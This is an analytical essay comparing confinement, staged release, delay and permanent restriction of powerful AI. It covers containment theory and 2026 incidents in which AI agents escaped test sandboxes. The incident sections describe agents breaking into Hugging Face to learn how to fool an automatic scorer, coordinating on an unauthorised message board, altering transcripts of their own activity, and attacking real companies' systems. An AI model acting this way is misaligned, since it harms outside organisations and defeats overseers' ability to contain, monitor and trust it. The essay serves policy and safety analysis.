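# Confining, delaying or forbidding powerful AI: how the strategies compare

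## Four ways of holding back powerful AI

Companies and governments have four broad strategies for holding back powerful artificial intelligence (AI). They can seal a system off while it runs, limit who may use it, delay building or releasing it, or forbid it. On 30 November 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies took public positions on these choices. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that developers needed to slow down enough to steer safely. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

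Amodei's proposal concerns the speed of AI development, which can slow down and still reach the same outcome, whereas Altman and Brockman's concerns the outcome itself. Altman added the same day, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduced, that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. Each strategy acts at a different stage of building these systems, so telling them apart requires knowing roughly how companies build them.

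### From pretraining to public release

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability yet reached. It is a neural network, which consists of layers of small processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training means showing the network examples and adjusting the weights whenever it gets something wrong. For most purposes the finished weights are the model, so anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run it.

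The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers usually build an AI model. They first collect and clean their data. In pretraining, they feed a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge that is not yet fit for any particular job.

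Post-training comes next. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. Sometimes people judge the outputs, but in mathematics and programming an automatic check can judge the answers. During post-training, developers also do much of their work on alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its developers or users intend. They alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them.

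Developers then connect the model to other software, such as filters, web access and tools for acting on a computer. The company can offer the resulting system to its own staff, to outsiders or to both. To release a model to outsiders, it can keep the weights on machines it controls and let customers send requests to them (a closed model), or publish the weights for anyone to download (an open-weight model). Running a trained model of either kind is called inference.

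Confinement applies whenever the model runs, including during reinforcement learning and testing. The model produces outputs during these stages and may also take actions on a computer, so developers often run both stages in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Staged release applies when the company first gives outsiders access to the model, and again each time it widens that access. Delay can apply at any stage, but most naturally at the start of pretraining or on the day of release. Permanent restriction applies earliest, because its supporters want the forbidden training run never to begin. Many would enforce this through a cap on training compute, the number of calculations that go into training a model.

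### Four definitions and three questions

Confinement, also called containment or boxing in older writing, means limiting what a system can reach or affect while it runs. A developer might cut a model off from the internet, withhold passwords, or let it act only on a copy of the real files.

Staged release means giving access to a model in steps, first to a few vetted users and later to many. Nothing obliges a company to take the later steps. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists "structured access", which is controlled access for a limited set of users, among the means of keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. Such an arrangement could stay unchanged for years.

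Delay means developing or releasing a system later than one could, while still intending to go ahead. A pause stops work for a time, and a slowdown lowers its pace. Amodei wants a slowdown, which he calls "pacing". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that this does not mean halting model training. A pause in one activity can amount to a slowdown for the whole company. Anthropic, for example, has put off pretraining its next model but carried on with smaller-scale research, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Scott Alexander's 2023 essay *Pause For Thought* separated a simple pause from a "surgical" one, whose backers choose the moment with care, and a "regulatory" one, whose backers have a political plan for using the time.

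Permanent restriction is a prohibition or a limit on capability with no planned end. In its early statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI wrote that it was neither possible nor desirable for society to permanently stop developing AI that is generally smarter than humans. Its position in 2026 is more guarded, in that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

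Three questions separate the four strategies: what does the strategy restrict, for how long, and who must agree to it?

| Strategy | What it restricts | For how long | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confinement | The system: its connections, tools and permissions | While the system runs, or until its developer trusts it | The developer |
| Staged release | The users | Until the developer widens access | The developer, so long as it keeps the weights |
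| Delay | Development or release | A set period, or until a stated condition holds | The developer for its own models; its rivals too, if the frontier is to slow |
| Permanent restriction | Development above some level of capability | No planned end | In the end, every state where such development could take place |

Most of the political difficulty is in the last column. A company can confine its own model immediately, without anyone else's agreement. It can also delay on its own, but not for long without falling behind. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports Amodei's remarks that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Alexander raised a worse version of the problem in 2023. The companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey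 a pause, so an unenforced pause mainly holds back the careful ones.

Amodei's case against a pause arguably conflates how long it should last with who must agree to it. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. Only the first depends on who joins. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that if Amodei would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, he should say so, and if he would oppose even that, he should say that his other two reasons are enough by themselves. The answer matters because someone whose only worry is rivals has a reason to seek an agreement with them, while someone who thinks the benefits are too great to forgo does not.

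### Three hard cases

In internal deployment, a company trains a model and lets only its own staff use it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that this may be temporary or permanent. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, while other models might never leave the company.

A model kept inside the company is a staged release that has stopped at its first step, because the restriction falls on its users. It is a confined model only if the company also limits what it can reach. The model may have wide access to the company's code, data and chips, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers increasingly use their most capable models to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight.

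Keeping a model in-house delays customers' access, but it also doesn't necessarily slow AI development. A few weeks before Amodei's essay, the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research, which had reviewed Anthropic's internal data at the company's invitation, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers attributed much of the gain to help from AI, ABC News reports. A developer that withholds a model from the public and uses it to help build the next one may be speeding up development.

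The law has only begun to cover AI companies' internal use of their own systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicted that companies would first use their most advanced systems internally, and found that governance of that use appeared to be absent. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal use. Amodei's proposed legislation would require risk assessments before a training run, before internal use and before commercial release.

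A pause with no end date is harder to classify. A delay by definition includes an intention to go ahead, but announcing an intention is easy, so it helps to ask what would end the pause. Anthropic's postponement of pretraining has no firm end, since Amodei says the company will extend it if safety progress disappoints, but it is a delay because the company has said it will review the decision in January and what it will look at. A moratorium that continued until every party voted to lift it, with no stated condition for doing so, would be a permanent restriction whatever its sponsors intended, because any party that profited from the standstill could keep it going indefinitely.

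Whether a strategy counts as a delay does not depend on its length either. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and others, would prevent the development of superintelligence for two decades, according to a summary by Barnett and colleagues. It has a planned end, so by the definitions here it is a delay.

A ban can be written to lapse once developers show the forbidden systems to be safe. Barnett and colleagues want a halt to be reversible once safety is assured. OpenAI proposes a similar rule in smaller steps, in which developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of several capability thresholds. Such a rule is a delay of unknown length if it specifies what evidence would be enough, but a permanent ban in practice if nobody can specify that. OpenAI's proposal is partly a delay and partly a permanent ban, because it names a focus only for the first threshold, which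 is monitorability, or how well people can keep track of what a model is doing. The later thresholds have no criteria yet.

OpenAI's proposed limit on superintelligence relative to people belongs in a different category. It is a permanent restriction, although its level could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The rationale is that something vastly beyond human understanding may be beyond human control even if perfectly aligned, so proof of alignment would not remove the reason for the limit.

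### Misuse and loss of control

The strategies address two dangers, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm that people do with an AI system, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists scams, blackmail, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Some of this misuse is already common. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The report judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this, but its evidence stops before December 2025, so it does not cover the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task.

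Alignment directly addresses loss of control, since a system that pursues what its developers intend has no reason to escape their control. It does less to prevent misuse, because a model that does what its user intends will also help a user with bad intentions. Developers therefore train models to refuse some requests. In those cases the developer and the user want different things, and the model can be aligned with only one of them.

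Confinement mainly addresses loss of control. A model that cannot reach the outside world can do less damage there, whatever its goals, but a person with access to it can still get dangerous information from it. Isolation does help against misuse by people who would steal the model. UA.News reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make their weights harder to steal.

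Staged release, by contrast, mainly protects against misuse. A small group of vetted users is less likely to include a criminal, and a company that runs the model on its own machines can watch for abuse and cut people off. These protections end if the company publishes the weights, because nobody can recall an open-weight model and its safeguards are easier to remove. Staged release protects less against loss of control, because the developer's own staff have the model from the start and are likely to give it the widest permissions.

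Delay and permanent restriction address both dangers, but mainly for models that do not exist yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates two sources of risk. "Step hazard" comes from advancing to a stronger model with unknown properties, and it accrues per unit of capability gained. "State hazard" comes from operating a given model, and it accrues per month. A pause stops the step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard continues. If the state hazard is a steady 1 percent a month, the chance of catastrophe within a year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent, even with no new training. By this accounting, a slowdown leaves the total step hazard unchanged and gives the state hazard longer to build up, because it spreads the same capability gains over more months. The extra months help only if safety research turns them into protection.

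Barnett and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by looking at enforcement. They distinguish between the powers to restrict training, post-training and inference, and point out that once dangerous systems exist, governments would need to concentrate on inference. *The Closing Window* (2026) includes this in a plan to restrain AI development through thresholds on training compute. The plan would let people keep running today's systems, on the grounds that these are not catastrophically dangerous. If a catastrophically dangerous model were created, the authorities would also have to monitor inference, even on small clusters of chips capable of running it. A late prohibition would therefore have to control what existing models do and who can run them, as confinement and restricted access do, everywhere there are enough chips to run them.

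## Confinement in theory

The argument for confinement has three premises:

1. Developers can isolate a powerful system, so that it affects the outside world only in ways they have authorised.
2. People can judge from outside which of its outputs are safe to use.
3. What they gain from those outputs is worth having.

If all three premises are true, people can benefit from a powerful system without knowing its goals or solving alignment first. But the premises must all be true of the same system under the same arrangement. A developer can make isolation almost perfect by letting nothing out, but then gains nothing from the system. The developer can also gain more by accepting answers that nobody can check.

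### What a container has to do

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) defines confinement by two requirements for the container. It must prevent an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human ability across most intellectual tasks, from tampering with its environment without authorisation. It must also keep people's observations of the AGI trustworthy while they test it.

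The requirement about observations matters because developers confine a system partly to find out whether they can trust it. If the system can edit the record of its own behaviour, a clean record is no evidence that it can be trusted. Babcock and colleagues therefore want a programmer who inspects the system to see the computation that actually took place, repeated tests to give the same result, and automatic checks that shut the system down and that it cannot remove. Cutting the network connection, which is probably what most people picture as boxing an AI, does not protect the test data.

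Developers also have to choose how strong to make the container before they know how strong it needs to be. They run tests because they do not yet know what the system can do, so the container has to hold a system significantly more intelligent than they expect. Babcock and colleagues write that the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe "are not necessarily safe themselves".

Developers could always choose the strongest confinement measures, but these can make a system much less useful. Babcock and colleagues call a measure light if it takes about as much effort as adopting a software library, medium if it noticeably compromises performance or ease of development, and heavy if it severely hinders the system's usefulness. In 2016 they thought light measures were enough for the research of the day, but unlikely to be enough for systems with a demonstrated ability to improve themselves.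 Developers who now use their best models to automate AI research are getting close to having such systems.

### From Lampson to the oracle

The confinement problem is older than concern about superintelligence. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on his confidential data and fears that it will pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson wanted a way to confine any program so that it could not leak the data, no matter how it was written.

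Lampson pointed out that confinement is a constraint someone can impose on a program when it runs, rather than a property of the program, so the customer does not need to understand the program. It is enough to forbid a confined program from calling any other program. Lampson named this rule total isolation and thought it "quite impractical", because it rules out even innocuous-looking requests to the operating system, which can leak data. His relaxed version lets a confined program call others if they are also confined or the customer trusts them. The customer then has to trust the operating system to block every channel through which data might pass, including channels that nobody intended for communication. Lampson doubted that there was a rigorous way to identify all of these channels in even a moderately complex system. Where blocking a channel would be too burdensome, he suggested limiting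 how much information could pass through it.

Even the bill is a channel, because the program's owner has to see it to get paid and the amount can carry information about the customer's data. A standard form of bill reduces this to a few bits or tens of bits, but Lampson thought reducing it to zero would take much more far-reaching measures. The same is true of any output people need for the arrangement to be worthwhile.

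Lampson set aside the risk that the program does its job badly. He saw no general technical solution, but noted that the customer would have the incorrect outputs as evidence when he claimed his money back. This offers little protection with a powerful AI system, because its users may not recognise a bad answer, or may recognise it only after acting on it. There may also be nobody left who can pay compensation.

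In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers applied the idea to superintelligence. He imagined a "leakproof singularity", in which people create AI systems inside a simulated world and watch how they behave there before deciding whether to give them access to ours. He concluded that a fully leakproof version was impossible or at least pointless, because even observing the simulation lets information out. He also worried about information going in, because a superintelligence that understood human psychology could work out how to persuade people to release it. Strict confinement would therefore mean neither talking to the system nor letting it learn about us. Developers of today's language models give up that safeguard when they train the models on enormous amounts of human writing.

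There is a little evidence on how well human gatekeepers resist persuasion. Babcock and colleagues describe a role-playing experiment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played a confined AI. He persuaded the people playing his gatekeepers to let him out, although they had a financial incentive to refuse, and others later repeated the result. This is weak evidence about how a trained team would behave, because nothing dangerous was in the box, but a powerful AI might also be more persuasive than a human. Babcock and colleagues suggest that above some level of intelligence an untrusted system should not hold two-way conversations with anyone, and that above a still higher level people should handle even its logs with great care.

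Chalmers thought it almost certainly impossible to confine a superintelligence that wanted to get out. He was more hopeful about early, less capable systems, which he expected people could study for an initial period without giving them control over our world. Babcock and colleagues were also more hopeful about systems nearer the human level. They admitted that no existing software met all their requirements, but believed that developers could build a secure container by layering existing techniques, so that a fault in one layer would not defeat the whole. If each of three layers fails once in a hundred attempts and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts. If the layers share a weakness, and the system is good at finding weaknesses, the figure may be closer to one in a hundred. It is therefore plausible that developers can isolate a powerful system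 up to some level of capability, but nobody knows what that level is.

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined a compromise called an oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions, and found that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. One way to make an oracle safer is to restrict the form of its answers. Babcock and colleagues accept that a system limited to a few multiple-choice questions could not talk its way out, but they expect the limit to make it much less useful. The protection also weakens as people ask more questions. A yes or no carries one bit of information, but if people build a plan from twenty such answers, the oracle has selected one of about a million possible plans.

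### The usefulness dilemma

Confinement seems either to remove a system's benefit or to fail to confine it. A system that produces no output is useless, but if people follow its advice, it is already affecting the world through their actions.

Developers can learn from watching a sealed system, so the claim that it is useless is slightly too strong. Finding out in a sealed test that a model behaves badly is valuable, even if developers use none of the model's work. Babcock and colleagues have this kind of use in mind, which is why they care so much about trustworthy observations. However, companies that spend billions on a model want to do more than watch it.

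The other half of the dilemma is also less damaging than it looks. When an isolated system's answers must pass through a person before anything happens, a disastrous recommendation does no harm if that person recognizes it and rejects it. Isolation gives people the chance to check, so its value depends mostly on how well they can judge the outputs. A confined system is therefore best suited to work whose results are hard to find but easy to check.

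### A proof, a drug and an economic policy

Mathematics comes closest to this ideal. People can ask a confined system to prove a theorem in a formal language, where every step follows fixed rules, and then check the steps with a short program. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why, so even a superintelligence with terrible goals could not get a correct checker to accept a false theorem. People still have to make sure that the checker has no faults and that the formal statement means what they think it means, but neither task gets harder as the system gets more intelligent. They can also throw away everything the system wrote and keep only the fact that the theorem is true.

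A drug candidate is harder to judge. Chemists can make the molecule and test it on cells, then on animals, then on volunteers, without understanding why the system chose it. But these tests take years and catch only some kinds of harm. If none of 3,000 volunteers suffers a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about one in a thousand, which would be a thousand people among a million patients. (The upper limit on the rate, at 95 percent confidence, is roughly three divided by the number of volunteers.)

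Drug trials also rely on the unstated assumption that the inventor did not design the drug to pass the trial and do harm later. A misaligned system that knew how the trials worked might do just that. The same trial results are therefore weaker evidence when an untrusted system designed the drug. Regulators could respond with longer trials and a slower introduction, or by accepting only molecules that work in ways chemists already understand. Each precaution gives something up, but much of the benefit could remain. Doctors can also stop prescribing a drug that turns out to be harmful.

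Now suppose the system recommends a new tax code. Its effects would take years to appear and would be hard to separate from those of everything else that happened in that time, since no government can rerun the same period under the old code. Economists still argue about the results of reforms that humans designed long ago. In practice, ministers would have to judge the proposal by the system's own argument for it.

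They could try the policy in one region first, or have the system commit to predictions that would expose a mistake early. They could also insist on a policy whose reasoning economists can follow unaided. That would exclude the obvious traps, but it would also exclude any advice that was good for reasons the economists couldn't understand. Such advice is presumably why anyone would consult a superintelligence about tax.

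Even if the isolation is equally strong in all three cases, it protects people far better when they are checking a proof than when they are choosing a tax code. Some valuable work, such as driving a car, leaves no time for a person to check each action. The premise that the gains are worth having therefore holds only for some kinds of work. A developer who relies on confinement has to accept the smaller set of uses or gradually relax the checks.

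### The containment problem and the halting problem

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue that no program could, in general, judge a system's outputs for people when they cannot do so themselves. Their proof relies on the halting problem, the task of determining from a description of a program and its input whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

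No program can solve the halting problem for every case. If someone had written one, called Halt, a programmer could use it to write another program, Contrary. Contrary reads the text of any program and uses Halt to check whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If Halt's output is yes, Contrary runs forever, and if it is no, Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what Halt predicts. So Halt gets at least one case wrong, and no perfect version of it can exist. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable.

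Alfonseca and colleagues define a superintelligent machine as one that runs a program R on an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to the result. The machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict that R will harm humans, and otherwise lets it act. Such a strategy needs a test, which they call Harm(R, D), that always finishes and always correctly determines whether running R on D will harm humans. They prove that no such test exists.

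1. Assume that Harm exists and works for every program and every input.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Build a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I and then, if T ever stops, carries out an action that harms humans.
3. Running T harms nobody by itself, because it is a pure calculation cut off from the world. So HaltHarm harms humans if T stops on I, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
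4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. If the answer is yes, T stops on I, and if the answer is no, T never stops.
5. T and I could be any program and any input, so Harm would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, and therefore Harm does not exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from harm to containment by assuming that a superintelligence can imitate any other program, receive any input and take harmful actions. A control strategy for such a machine would have to handle cases like HaltHarm, so no algorithm can provide one.

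The construction is old. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), presents the result as an application of Rice's theorem. This 1953 theorem states that no general procedure can tell which programs have a given property, if the property concerns what a program computes and some programs have it while others lack it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof, which also builds a machine that first runs an arbitrary program and has the property only if that program stops.

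Developers cannot get a general guarantee about one AI system by assigning another, even a more intelligent one, to watch it. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that any machine is a physical device, and that as far as physicists know, no physical device can compute something that an ordinary computer could not compute given enough time and memory. A superintelligence could be much faster at the problems that computers can solve, but it could not solve the halting problem.

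### What the proof leaves open

The proof rules out a test that is right about every possible program, but developers only need to confine the one they have built. Many individual programs are easy to judge. For example, a program that prints the date and stops is harmless. The Max Planck Society's announcement of the result, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, correctly explains that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would harm the world, though its title makes a much broader claim.

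Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply and point out that even tiny programs can be too hard to analyse. Their example is the busy beaver, the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. In 2016 mathematicians did not know which program with only five internal states held the record, because about forty candidates behaved too irregularly to analyse. The best one known ran for 47,176,870 steps. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge produced a machine-checked proof that no five-state program runs longer and then stops. So a problem with no general solution was solved in a particular case, but it took decades of work, and a frontier model is far more complicated than a five-state program.

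The proof also depends on requiring the guard to allow every harmless program. A guard that may refuse harmless programs can be entirely safe if it runs only those it has a proof are safe. It will then refuse some safe programs because nobody can prove that they are safe. In the announcement, co-author Iyad Rahwan says that the result "makes the containment algorithm unusable". That is true of an algorithm that must answer every case correctly, but an algorithm that refuses any program it has not cleared within a time limit is usable.

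Alfonseca and colleagues argue that such a guard would refuse nearly everything of value. Engineers already prove that some programs are correct, for example in train scheduling, but only for highly restricted kinds of program and input. A machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change has to take in the state of the world, which these methods cannot handle. This may well be right, but the argument is about usefulness and does not depend on the halting problem. It restates the usefulness dilemma with a program in place of the human judge.

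Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, are more optimistic about provable systems. They agree that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but argue that developers could assemble systems from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. They also want every system to have a built-in guarantee that it will stop. However, developers train frontier models instead of assembling them this way, and nobody has proved that the resulting billions of weights are aligned. Guaranteeing that a model stops is easier, since a developer can cut it off after a fixed number of steps, but a model that always stops can still give terrible advice.

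Fox disputes the use of Rice's theorem. He finds that it cannot in general settle whether a machine has a trait such as being contained, so deciding this is not necessarily impossible. An intuitive reason is that the theorem is about what a program computes, whereas the harm a machine does also depends on what it is connected to. The same program might be harmless on an isolated computer and catastrophic in charge of a power grid. Fox still does not think safety is easy to establish. Certainty requires a mathematical proof about the particular system. He calls this a tremendously high bar, though one that developers may be able to meet for certain systems and requirements.

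Lampson's version of confinement avoids this problem because it restricts what a program can do, which doesn't require predicting what it would do. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues assumes this kind of confinement, since running T is taken to harm nobody because T is cut off from the world. They show that no rule can always decide correctly when to end the confinement. The abstract of the 2016 preprint described "such containment" as impossible in principle, and in the later journal version Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues wrote "total containment" instead.

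Prediction would be hard even if there were a way around the theorem. A real computer has limited memory, so a program running on it must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. In principle, someone could always find out which by waiting. But even 1,000 bits of memory have about 10^301 possible states, so the wait could be longer than the age of the universe. To judge whether a new tax code would cause harm, a guard would have to forecast how millions of people would respond to it, which would be hopelessly difficult even if the halting problem had a solution.

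Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people run billions of programs every day without a formal guarantee of safety, and are confident for practical purposes that none of them will start a nuclear war. They rightly doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. People trust ordinary software partly because it does not look for ways around its restrictions. A system that did could find a rare case where the restrictions fail, even if ordinary use would never reach it, so a long record of safe operation with weaker systems would be poor evidence about it. How well a container holds such a system is an engineering question, and engineers have had some evidence on it since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into another company's computers.

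## Confinement in practice

Several times in 2026, AI models under test got into the computers of unrelated organisations. In one case the developer had underestimated what its models could do. In others someone had set up the isolation wrongly, and in one the testers had given the model internet access on purpose. These failures need different remedies, and some count against confinement more than others.

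### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, could attack computer systems. It ran them as agents, which use software tools to work through a task in many steps. The agents attempted a set of exercises called ExploitGym in what OpenAI (2026) described as a highly isolated environment, with no direct internet access. They escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

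The agents took test solutions from a production database there. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the same kind of exercise. The agents also used four accounts on other online services.

Activity leading up to the breach began in May. The intrusion peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped it. When Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, OpenAI did not know that its models were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. OpenAI had an internal alert on 19 July, found evidence of its models' involvement on 20 July, and publicly claimed responsibility the next day. Forlini (2026) takes the July timeline in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports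 on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* from OpenAI's technical report, where the company concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

OpenAI asked two independent research groups, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) and Redwood Research, to examine what the agents did from 7 to 13 July. The groups identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages on a board OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of these agents took part in the attack. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers as legitimate. OpenAI had first said that the agents broke in to steal answers. Forlini reports that the agents also modified transcripts of their earlier activities.

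OpenAI's environment did badly on both of Babcock and colleagues' requirements, isolation and trustworthy observations, although the researchers still had about 1,300 transcripts to work from. The incident also bears out Babcock and colleagues' warning that a container must be able to hold a system more capable than its developers expect. OpenAI built the environment to test hacking ability, and the models were good enough at hacking to escape from it.

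OpenAI deactivated the research prototype and restricted access to it. Schneier asked why nobody was charging the company under American computer-crime law, and compared the case to the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet after a graduate student released it as an experiment in 1988.

### Errors in setting up the isolation

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. That search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

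In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model then entered a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into strangers' accounts, then stopped when it recognised they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after failing to abort its task.

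All four incidents, seven runs in total, occurred in environments built by the same outside partner. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but the partner had left the connection open by mistake, so no model had to break out of its environment to get online.

OpenAI had its own configuration error on 20 September, two months after it began strengthening its isolation. A model in training reached the live internet from an environment meant to be sealed and contacted an outside chatbot. This time monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

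Other companies have had trouble too. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) mentions a similar disclosure by Meta, and ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) names Google among the companies affected. Both mentions are too brief to show whether the isolation was faulty or the models were stronger than expected.

### A test with the internet left on

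On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. The limits on the model were rules about what it was allowed to do, so no container failed.

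The institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (8.2 percent). With so few runs, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 15 percent, but ten cases are too many to be a single freak event. Developers run tests of this kind many thousands of times. If each run has an independent 8.2 percent chance of an unsanctioned action, the chance of at least one is about 57 percent in ten runs and 99 percent in fifty.

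The rate does not show how often the model would do this for an ordinary customer, because the institute was testing the model's hacking ability with its safeguards off. The rate counts all unsanctioned actions equally, whether trivial or grave, and does not measure how often containers fail.

| What failed | Cases | What would help most |
|---|---|---|
| The developer underestimated the models' ability | OpenAI, July | Attacking the container with the strongest available models before relying on it |
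| Someone set up the isolation wrongly | Anthropic's four incidents; OpenAI, September | Checking the seal before every run |
| Nobody intended isolation | UK AI Security Institute | Explicit limits on the task, monitoring that can stop a run, better alignment |

Anthropic now asks its outside testers to do nearly all of this. It asks them to verify the isolation before each evaluation, have the model try to escape under close supervision and inside a second sandbox, and run a monitor that can end the exercise. It also asks them to confirm that each task has a solution, because a model given an impossible task often looks elsewhere for one. Finally, it asks them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"), because a description can turn out to be false, as it did in all four incidents, leaving the model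 with no instruction to follow.

### Were these fair tests?

A defender of confinement could object that the incidents mostly reflect careless set-up in unusual tests, in which the companies had switched off most of their protections. Released models come with filters that block hacking, and the testers had removed these to measure the models' full capabilities. Anthropic later checked the filters of its released model Claude Fable 5 against the three incidents it had studied in depth, and found that the filters would have blocked all three. It also believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. In August, Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* similarly described a recurring operational failure without evidence of malicious intent.

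The objection is sound for ordinary customers, but it isn't an adequate defense of confinement. Developers are willing to remove the other protections during a test because they expect the container to hold, so it has to hold during those tests. People also often make configuration errors. When Anthropic reviewed its recent evaluations, it found various misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox. If a container is safe only when nobody makes a mistake, it isn't safe enough for a system that will find the mistake. Configuration errors also don't explain the Hugging Face intrusion, in which the models got through a flaw that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about.

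Anthropic has also changed its mind about how much carelessness explains its own cases. In July it called them closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning described the internet as a simulation. It has since concluded that this reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. When its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

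Anthropic says that its pre-release auditing had not revealed misalignment this severe. The audit missed the conduct that the container was needed for, which is a problem for any developer that hopes to choose a container based on how a model behaves when examined. The company has since added tests based on the incidents. In one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about what these rates mean outside a simulation.

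### The price of stronger isolation

After the July intrusion, OpenAI first halted frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each job before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the result as "great cost and delays to frontier research". A significant number of jobs involving OpenAI's next model, Astra, were still waiting at that point. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the September breach stopped training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models for another 11 days.

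Monitoring continually uses compute. OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored, or about one extra chip for every five running monitored models. The share varies a lot from job to job.

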